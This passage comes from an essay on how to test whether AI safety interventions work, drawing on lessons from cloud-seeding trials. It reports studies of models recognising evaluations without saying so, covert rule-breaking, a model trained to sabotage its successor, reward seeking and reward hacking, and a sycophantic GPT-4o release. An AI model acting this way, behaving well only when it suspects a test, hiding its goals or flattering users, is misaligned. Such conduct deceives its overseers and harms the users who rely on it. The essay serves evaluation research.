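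Ordinary training can also raise recognition of tests. Apollo Research found that the share of samples mentioning a test rose from 2.0% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run aimed only at capabilities. The untreated arm therefore needs as much other training as the treated arm, or the comparison will mix the effect of the safety training with a difference in recognition. The possible rise in recognition also complicates the study of midtraining, where scores on all the chat tests except blackmail improved during reinforcement learning. OpenAI did not measure recognition in that study and lists it as something future work should control for.

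Apollo Research also tested its training against covert actions on a version of o4-mini that it had first trained to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor. The sabotage largely stopped, but when the researchers probed further, they still found cases in which the model broke the rules to pursue its goal. Without that probing, they could have concluded that the goal was gone when it was only partly hidden. This model did not resist the training, and one that did might be harder to correct.

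In a separate experiment, the benefit mostly survived further training on skills such as coding. The rate of covert actions by o4-mini rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still less than a tenth of the original rate. But the researchers noticed that the model had begun to treat the rules slightly more as suggestions.

### Making tests harder to recognise

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tried to make tests harder for models to recognise by making them more realistic. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In their scenarios, four models worked as research assistants inside an AI company and had chances to sabotage safety research. One AI played the user and supplied the results of the model's actions. The setup imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and the researchers studied the real product's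 tools and messages to make the imitation convincing.

They distinguished two ways a model might recognise a test. The surroundings might look fake, for example because a command returns an implausible result, or the task itself might seem suspicious, because few users ask an assistant to reduce the desire for self-preservation in the model that will replace it.

To check whether the simulated surroundings looked real, the researchers took tasks from their own staff's everyday use of Claude Code and reran them in the simulation. They then showed models a real session and a simulated one and asked which was the test. The best model was right only 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. The sabotage scenarios were still easier to tell from real work, and the models often cited how sensitive the tasks were. The researchers had therefore solved much of the problem of unrealistic surroundings,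 but the tasks themselves could still reveal the test.

A task that looks like a test to the model undermines an evaluation less if real users also bring that task to the model, because it will look like a test in ordinary use too. This defence is weaker for rare, high-stakes tasks that companies don't yet give to models. It also doesn't help if the model behaves well in both settings only because the task looks like a test, and the task looks less like one as such work becomes routine.

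The models also differed in how often they raised the possibility of a test without prompting:

| Model | Mentions without reasoning | Mentions with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |
| Pre-release Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.7% | 17.1% |

GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but Souly and colleagues could not read its reasoning, so this zero says little.

Such figures can change depending on which attempts testers count. The AI playing the user could rewind a conversation and try another approach if the model grew suspicious or refused. Counting only the final attempt makes the model look less suspicious than counting every attempt, so the researchers recorded both, along with the average. They also note that the AI playing the user may have settled on an attempt in which it failed to notice the model's suspicion.

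The researchers found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. An AI judge flagged a few cases, but all those that people reviewed were false alarms. This is reassuring about the situations tested, though a model might sabotage research only when it was confident it would not be caught. These scenarios are also poorly suited to testing whether a safety intervention reduces sabotage, because there is none to reduce.

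Models may also recognise tests without mentioning it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model. The first describes in words the original model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing text. The second tries to reconstruct those numbers from the description alone. Vague descriptions make the reconstruction worse, so training favours informative ones. When Anthropic used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

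The training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that a description is true, so the researchers checked their cases with other methods. If the finding is right, counts based on written reasoning are too low, and the worst case calculated for o3 could be too optimistic. A developer would need to know whether recognition that doesn't appear in the written reasoning had also risen during safety training.

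Models may also learn to do whatever earns a good grade. In July 2026 Apollo Research announced a study that found production reinforcement learning makes models seek reward more. A model could then behave better in tests because it predicts more accurately what the grader will reward, whether or not it identifies the situation as a test.

### Right answers by the wrong route

Looking inside a model could in principle show why its behaviour changed. Researchers usually do this by editing the model's activations and observing how its output changes. Suppose a model reads the start of a sentence about a king and is about to continue with "he". If researchers replace some of its activations with those from a sentence about a queen and the model writes "she" instead, they would normally conclude that the model stores gender where they made the change and uses it to choose the pronoun.

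This conclusion can be wrong if the edit creates activations that never occur when the model reads real text. These activations may trigger normally inactive parts of the model that happen to push it towards the expected answer. The edit then works through a mechanism that the model doesn't use on real text. The grooves in early photographs of seeded clouds may be a similar case, if they were made by the aircraft rather than by the dry ice.

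Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how easily this happens by planting false routes in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The planted routes were inactive on every ordinary prompt tested, so the models' answers did not change. After an edit, the researchers could switch these routes off to see whether the result depended on them. They made 1,405,500 edits in all.

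One popular method searches for the edit that most reliably produces the desired answer. On the pronoun task, when the more visible kinds of planted route were present, 81 to 100% of the method's successful edits got more than half of their effect from those routes. The search selects only for the answer, so it favours any route that produces it. When Liu and Chen kept the search out of the part of the activations that actually carried gender, it still found successful edits, mostly through the planted routes.

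Researchers had hoped to catch such cases by measuring how far an edit moves activations from their normal values. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures did worse than guessing, because edits that worked by a false route tended to stay closer to normal than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen did better with a test that forces later parts of the model back into their normal range and checks how much of the effect remains. For the more visible false routes, their test ranked a false success as more suspicious than a genuine one 82 to 100% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On the three larger models, this fell to between 39 and 70% when every part stayed within its own normal range and only the combination was unusual. A refinement helped in some of these cases, but not reliably.

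These figures show what can happen when false routes exist, but they don't measure how common the routes are. In unmodified versions of three of the models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on activity outside the normal range. In the fourth, Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one restricted kind of edit on a grammar task. The check would miss false routes that stay within the normal range.

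A safety researcher risks making an edit that stops a model from deceiving people in tests without changing what caused the deception. The behavioural result would be real, but it would give little reason to expect the edit to work on a different task.

### What interpretability tools can support

The leading groups in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, have scaled back their aim of explaining models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from reverse-engineering whole models to problems that bear more directly on safety. Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts, and now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about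 18 months.

This is partly because researchers have found it difficult to explain a model's workings completely, but have had more success translating its internal activity into text. Anthropic now uses such tools as the basis for monitors on deployed models. Its staff also use them to investigate incidents, where it is important to know what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved. But Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

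The need for them is growing because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As this continues, counting how often a model mentions a test, as Apollo Research did in 2025, will miss more cases where the model recognizes one.

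For now, the tools are more useful for questioning a safety result than for certifying one. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review of Google DeepMind's approach, recounts how Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misalignment rate of 0% in an Anthropic test. The researchers found this suspicious, and it turned out the model had recognised the test. A tool that is sometimes wrong can still prompt that kind of check, but it is much riskier to conclude that a model has no hidden motives because such a tool found none.

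### Predicting where an effect will carry over

Developers cannot test a model in every situation its users will create, so the case for a safety intervention has to rest partly on an idea of how the intervention works. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue for using evidence about mechanisms alongside behavioural tests, partly because a deceptive model could pass the tests. They are unsure whether current methods are good enough to deal with such failures, and warn that partial understanding can create false confidence.

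For the documents about AI behaviour, several explanations fit the first study but lead to different predictions for the second. Knowing the mechanism could help researchers choose between those predictions.

| Possible effect of the documents | Prediction for OpenAI's tests | Fit with the results |
|---|---|---|
| They change how the model expects any AI to behave | Documents about good AIs help more than those about bad AIs in all tests | Only on the two-option questions |
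| They teach which answer is right in questions like these | Differences appear only on the two-option questions | Good, except that both kinds of document helped on some chat tests |
| They help later training to improve behaviour | Both kinds of document help after later training | Good for some chat tests, poor for agent tasks |
| They make the model better at recognising tests | Both kinds help wherever the model can recognise a test | Unknown |

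More than one of these explanations may be true. If the second were the main one, a developer would not expect more documents of the same kind to make agents safer. If the third were, the documents might be worth adding, provided good safety training followed. In May 2026 Anthropic announced results that lend some support to a version of this idea. Its researchers used midtraining to teach models the content of the written specification for their behaviour, and found that this improved how the models generalised from later safety training.

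The explanations in the table came after the results, so each still needs to be tested with a new prediction. For example, if the documents change what a model expects of AIs in general, its activations during an agent task should differ depending on which documents it read, even when its actions do not. Researchers could look for this difference with the tools that turn activations into text, and check it with a second method.

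Such measurements would make a negative result much easier to interpret. OpenAI found no average effect on agents and could not tell at which step the intervention had failed. If the documents never changed the relevant activations, there were probably too few of them. If the change appeared after midtraining and then faded, the later training probably removed it, and a developer could try adding the documents at another stage. If the change lasted but made no difference to what the agents did, more documents would be unlikely to help. Tests of behaviour would still be needed, because a mechanism can be real and still have little effect, as may be true of the one SNOWIE observed.

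## Designing a trial for an AI safety intervention with a small effect

Cloud seeding researchers took decades to learn how to test a small effect, and AI developers can use much of what they learned. But because models differ from clouds, some of the precautions used in seeding trials are unnecessary for testing AI interventions, and others are inadequate.

### Replaying conversations

A developer can give two models the same test prompts, which no cloud seeding trial can match, and can also have both continue the same conversation. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) simulated mental health conversations up to a chatbot's first seriously concerning reply, then continued each one twice, once with that reply and once with a calmer version in its place. The chatbot's next reply was significantly less concerning after the calmer version.

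OpenAI does something similar with real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took the openings of past ChatGPT conversations, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted how often the new model misbehaved. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations, whereas Israel 4 collected 206 units in seven years.

Replay also makes tests harder for a model to recognise. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of standard tests as tests. It classified 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests.

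Replay is much better at finding large changes than small ones. Before looking at the outcomes for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that replay would predict misbehaviour rates better than assuming no change from the previous model, but overall it did not. Replay gave the closer forecast for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less. Its worst forecast was for a behaviour in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real service, which replaying more conversations would not have fixed. If a developer replays both the treated and the untreated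 model, errors that affect both equally will largely cancel.

Users respond to a safety change by rephrasing requests or moving to another product. This has no close parallel in cloud seeding, and a replay that stops after one reply does not capture it. Users also share workarounds, so those found in one arm of a live trial can spread to the other, much as silver iodide can drift into a control area.

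Models also change quickly. Williams and colleagues used conversations from four successive models in about eight months, so a slow trial may outlast the model it is testing. For a typical behaviour, rates of misbehaviour also varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although OpenAI was also updating the models' instructions. Comparing this month's rate with last month's is therefore unreliable, as it was with rainfall.

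The worst harms are too rare for a trial to measure by counting them. To show that a safeguard had halved a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, a developer would need about 470 million conversations per arm.

### How many conversations

Suppose a developer changes a model's training so that it less often claims to have finished work it has not done. The developer hopes to cut this behaviour from 2% to 1.5% of conversations, which would remove a quarter of the cases. For 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of conversations per arm is

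n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.015 × 0.985] / 0.005²

or about 10,800.

This assumes that the conversations are independent, but some users ask more often than others for work that invites false claims. If each user contributes five conversations, and the correlation between conversations from the same user is 0.1, the developer has to multiply the sample size by 1 + 4 × 0.1, or 1.4. That gives about 15,100 conversations per arm, from about 3,000 users. According to *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, medical researchers make the same correction when they randomize groups of patients.

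The correlation of 0.1 is a guess and could be far too low. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) repeated each of 36 tasks 13 times and found that the correction ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, which implies correlations between 0.12 and 0.95. One user's conversations probably vary more than repeats of one task, which would make their correlation lower, but even a correlation of 0.5 would raise the requirement to about 32,400 conversations per arm.

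Errors by the judge also increase the number of conversations needed. Suppose the judge catches 90% of the false claims and wrongly flags 1% of the good conversations. The measured rates would then be 2.78% and 2.34%, and wrongly flagged conversations would make up a large part of both. The gap shrinks and the noise grows, so the developer needs about 19,800 conversations per arm even if they are all independent. When a behaviour is this rare, reducing the judge's false alarms can take less work than collecting extra conversations.

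### How many training runs

These calculations compare two particular models. That is enough if the developer only wants to know whether to replace the current model with the new one. To find out whether the change in training works, and so whether to use it again, the developer has to repeat the training.

If repeated runs of the same training differ with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, Lehr's rule gives

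n = 16 × 0.3² / 0.5²

or about six runs per arm, however many conversations the developer scores. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, correct for the difficulty of estimating the variation between runs from only a few of them, and a correction of this kind raises the requirement here to about seven.

Six runs would be enough only if the developer could measure each model's rate almost perfectly. The table shows the trade-off if each run gets its own conversations, with five per user as before. The small-sample correction adds about one run to each row.

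| Runs per arm | Conversations per run | Conversations per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 43,000 | 260,000 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 51,000 |
| 12 | 2,400 | 29,000 |
| 20 | 1,050 | 21,000 |

Going from six runs to eight cuts the number of conversations the developer needs by about 80%. If all the models reply to the same conversations, much of the noise cancels and the developer needs even fewer.

Nobody knows in advance whether 0.3 is the right figure. The most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) was a harmfulness score that came out as 0.73 or 0.82 after the same training, depending on the random seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between training runs was roughly twice the sampling error researchers usually quote. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three runs with the same training objective gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and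 +0.110, so a researcher with only one run could have reported the wrong sign.

Training can also be quite stable. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found close agreement among five runs, though any two of them shared more than 80% of their training documents.

The developer therefore needs a pilot study, but a small one can underestimate the standard deviation. If five pilot runs give a standard deviation of 0.3, the true value could plausibly be 0.47, the upper limit of a one-sided 80% confidence interval. With that value, the trial would need 14 runs per arm. Knopov and Shvai found that planning with such an upper limit made trials much less likely to be too small.

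Many developers will be unable to afford this. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) explains that most of its results come from a single model because retraining costs much more than scoring extra conversations. It also reports repeating the last stage of training several times from the same midtrained model. This is a reasonable way to save money, but it doesn't measure variation from the earlier stages.

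### What to decide before the trial

The developer could start by replaying the same conversation openings through several treated and untreated models, with the training run as the unit. If the results are good, a live trial can compare one treated model with one untreated model, with the user as the unit. Randomizing individual conversations would let one person use both models and carry habits from one to the other. The choice of unit determines the sample size. At Wolf Creek Pass, researchers randomized six winters, so their sample size was six regardless of how many snow gauges they used.

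The primary outcome could be the share of conversations that contain a false claim that work is finished, measured over the four weeks after assignment. Naming this outcome in advance avoids the kind of dispute that followed Whitetop.

The developer will also want to show that the change does not make the model less useful, but a non-significant difference cannot show this. Knopov and Shvai recommend setting a margin in advance and claiming equivalence only if the confidence interval falls inside it. In one of their examples, two methods for training image models had nearly identical scores, but with two runs each, the chance of establishing equivalence was only about 3%. Raising it to 80% would have taken 12 runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal.

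In the live trial, each user's rate of false claims during the month before assignment can serve as a control variate. If its correlation with the rate during the trial is 0.5, a good adjustment removes a quarter of the variance. The correlation is likely to be lower for such a rare behaviour, so it makes sense to combine several earlier measurements, such as the kinds of task each user brings. In *Statistical Techniques and Key Issues for the Evaluation of Operational Weather Modification*, Hsu, Gabriel and Changnon tested this approach on Kansas rainfall and found that combining eight neighbouring counties into one control was consistently among the most powerful methods. A good control made a large difference in Israel 4, where adjusting for rainfall forecasts reduced the apparent gain from 19% to 1.8%.

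The plan should also name an outcome that the treatment cannot affect. Each user's first message after assignment would work, because the user writes it before seeing a reply from either model. If one arm's first messages contain far more requests for coding help than the other's, the developer should suspect bad luck or a fault in the assignment. A similar check at Climax showed that luck explained at least part of the gain.

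Whoever scores the conversations should not know which model wrote them. The trial should therefore mix the two arms together, remove version names and keep the judge's instructions fixed. Nobody should correct the data after someone has looked at the assignments. Gabriel and Changnon's *Piggyback Weather Experimentation* reports fears that researchers biased the data from the first Florida trial by repeatedly revising it when they already knew which days they had seeded.

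The developer should analyse all users in the arm they were randomly assigned to, including those who switch to another model. If a tenth of the treated users switch back to the old model, the measured effect shrinks by about a tenth and the trial needs nearly a quarter more users. Dropping those who switch could bias the result, because people who leave a model may be the ones it served badly. In the reanalysis of Israel 2, reclassifying some days and dropping others increased the apparent gain.

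A stopping rule should require stronger evidence to declare success than to stop for harm. The developer can end the trial at once if the new model does something dangerous, but should not declare success on the first good day. Israel 4's committee set a very strict threshold for declaring success early. Hsu and colleagues warn that trials tend to end either when the first results disappoint or when enough good ones have accumulated. They doubt that anyone can fully prevent this in seeding, where funding is uncertain. A four-week AI trial is much easier to finish as planned.

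Finally, an independent team should repeat the test with data that critics can examine. At Climax, the same team ran both trials and missed errors in the second. The next-model protocol lets an independent team repeat an AI trial on a model the developer could not have tuned the method for.

Private conversations are harder to publish than rainfall data, but outsiders can partly substitute public ones. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. When newer OpenAI models replied to these conversations, their rates of misbehaviour were on average within about a factor of three of the rates in real use. The errors were about 37 times larger for misbehaviour related to agent tasks, including false claims of finished work. An outside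 team could therefore use WildChat to check whether the treated model makes fewer false claims of finished work in those conversations, but could not use it to confirm that the rate in current use fell from 2% to 1.5%.

### Piggyback trials and staged releases

In the early 1980s Gabriel and Changnon proposed a compromise, the piggyback trial, for customers who wanted every suitable cloud seeded. Crews would seed them all but randomize the method, for example between dry ice and silver iodide, or between a high and a low dose. Since nobody knew which option was best, customers had little reason to object.

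A piggyback trial provides only indirect evidence of whether seeding works. If one dose brings significantly more rain than another, at least one of them must be affecting the rain. If repeated trials find no difference across a wide range of doses and materials, probably none of them has much effect.

The drawback is that two versions of a treatment usually differ less than treatment and no treatment. In Gabriel and Changnon's example, a trial would need eight years to detect a 20% gain over no seeding, but 16 years to detect a 14% difference between two methods. They suggested that farmers might accept a trial that left 20% of the opportunities unseeded and split the rest equally among four doses. Few seeding programmes have included a serious evaluation of any kind. *Evaluation of the Wyoming Winter Orographic Cloud Seeding Program* (Breed, Pocernich and colleagues, 2011) described Wyoming's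 as the only state-sponsored programme with a substantial one.

AI developers can do the same with safeguards. Suppose two training methods have both passed the usual safety checks and the developer has no good reason to prefer either. Randomly assigning users to them deprives nobody of protection. If one method gives a false-claim rate of 1.5% and the other 1.65%, detecting the difference takes about 108,000 independent conversations per arm. A sample that large is feasible for a popular chatbot, though not for a trial that depends on storms.

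A staged release makes it easy to arrange even a comparison with no treatment. If a developer plans to give a new model to 10% of users in the first week and everyone else later, most users will have to wait anyway. If the first 10% are chosen at random, the users who are still waiting can serve as the control group. To match the precision of a trial with 15,100 conversations per arm, the developer needs about 84,000 conversations in total, of which only 8,400 have to involve the new model.

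The choice has to be random, because people who volunteer for early access probably use the model differently from other users. The developer also has to compare users over the same days, since rates change over time. Medical researchers use a related design, the stepped-wedge trial, in which every clinic eventually gets the treatment, but in random order.

### Randomized trials in live systems

Randomized comparisons of deployed AI systems exist, though they often measure something other than safety. *MATRI* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned about 30,000 users of a maternal health assistant to one of two versions. One retrieved documents before answering, and the other relied on recognising the intent of a message. The analysis kept all assigned users, including the roughly four in five who never sent a substantive message. Users assigned to the document version sent an average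 of 1.14 messages, compared with 0.73 for the other version.

Usage is useful for a health service to know, but it is little evidence of whether the answers were safe. The team checked its safety triage separately, by having a language model score replies to 781 real queries. A trial also has to specify the denominator of its primary outcome, because usage can differ between versions. If both versions gave harmful answers at the same rate per message, the one with 57% more messages per user would produce 57% more harmful answers per user.

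*Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) randomly assigned people who had posted toxic comments online to talk with a chatbot or to a control group. None of the six outcomes, which included later toxicity and account suspensions, differed significantly between the chatbot and control groups. The trial shows that researchers can follow real behaviour for a month after an AI intervention, although it tested a conversation meant to change people rather than a way to make a model safer.

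By contrast, *Safety Nudges* (2026) recorded people's chatbot use for a week without warnings about risky replies, then for a week with them. This design can show whether people find the warnings useful, but not whether changes in their behavior come from the warnings or from something else, such as becoming more careful because they know researchers are recording them. Randomly delaying the warnings for half the participants would have provided a comparison group.

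OpenAI already runs A/B tests, which are randomized comparisons of two versions of a product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one that gave misleading results. In April 2025 the company tried an updated GPT-4o on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between replies and how much they used it. The results looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after the release began.

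A larger test that measured the same outcomes would probably have been just as encouraging, because many people like being agreed with. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and has since added one. The release also reached everyone in about a day, which left little time to compare users who had the update with those who didn't yet have it. A two-week staged release that measured sycophancy would have had a good chance of catching the problem while most users still had the old model.

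### Keeping an unproven safeguard

Developers will often have to decide whether to use a safeguard before anyone has shown that it works. Requiring statistical significance first can be a mistake, as it can be for a water manager who seeds clouds for a 1% gain. Suppose a service has ten million conversations a month, 2% of which contain a false claim of finished work. A safeguard costs $50,000 a month and has an even chance of either cutting the rate to 1.5% or doing nothing. On average, it would prevent 25,000 false claims a month, at $2 each. A developer who thinks preventing a false claim is worth $2 should keep the safeguard and look for a cheap way to test it.

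The calculation changes if the developer relies on the safeguard enough to remove another check that had been preventing 30,000 false claims a month. False claims then rise by 5,000 a month on average, and by 30,000 if the safeguard does nothing. Similarly, a water authority that cancels a desalination plant because it expects cloud seeding to bring more rain may run out of water. If it seeds clouds and still builds the plant, useless seeding wastes only the price of the flights.

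Jose and Stastny (2026) found in *Shallow Beliefs* that a safeguard can also do harm. Models that learn to reward hack, or exploit flaws in how developers score their work, can become misaligned in other ways too. Telling a model during training that reward hacking is acceptable can prevent this wider misalignment. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection in advance by training a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws.

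The method seemed to work at first. The model spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended that view in debates and approved of its own hacks. But when the researchers then trained it on coding problems that it could pass only by cheating, it became more misaligned than models that had learned to cheat without reading the documents. They repeated this last stage four times with the documents and five times without. The misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 without them. Every score with the documents was higher than every score without them, which would happen in only one of the 126 possible ways of labelling the nine runs (p = 0.008).

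This result comes from one model and one set of documents, so it does not show that such training usually backfires. But a developer who had stopped at the first checks would have believed the model was protected, and might have trained it on flawed problems with less supervision.

How much harm an unproven safeguard can do therefore depends mainly on what the developer does because of it. A filter that costs little, rarely blocks legitimate requests and is easy to switch off can reasonably stay in place for years without proof. Relying on the filter without proof is much harder to justify if the developer cites it as a reason to release a more dangerous model, because users are then worse off than they would be with no filter if it turns out to do nothing. For harms too rare to count, a trial of ordinary conversations can't show whether the filter works. The developer can still ask experts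 to try to defeat it. Until they have tried hard and failed, the developer should decide on the release as though the filter had no effect.
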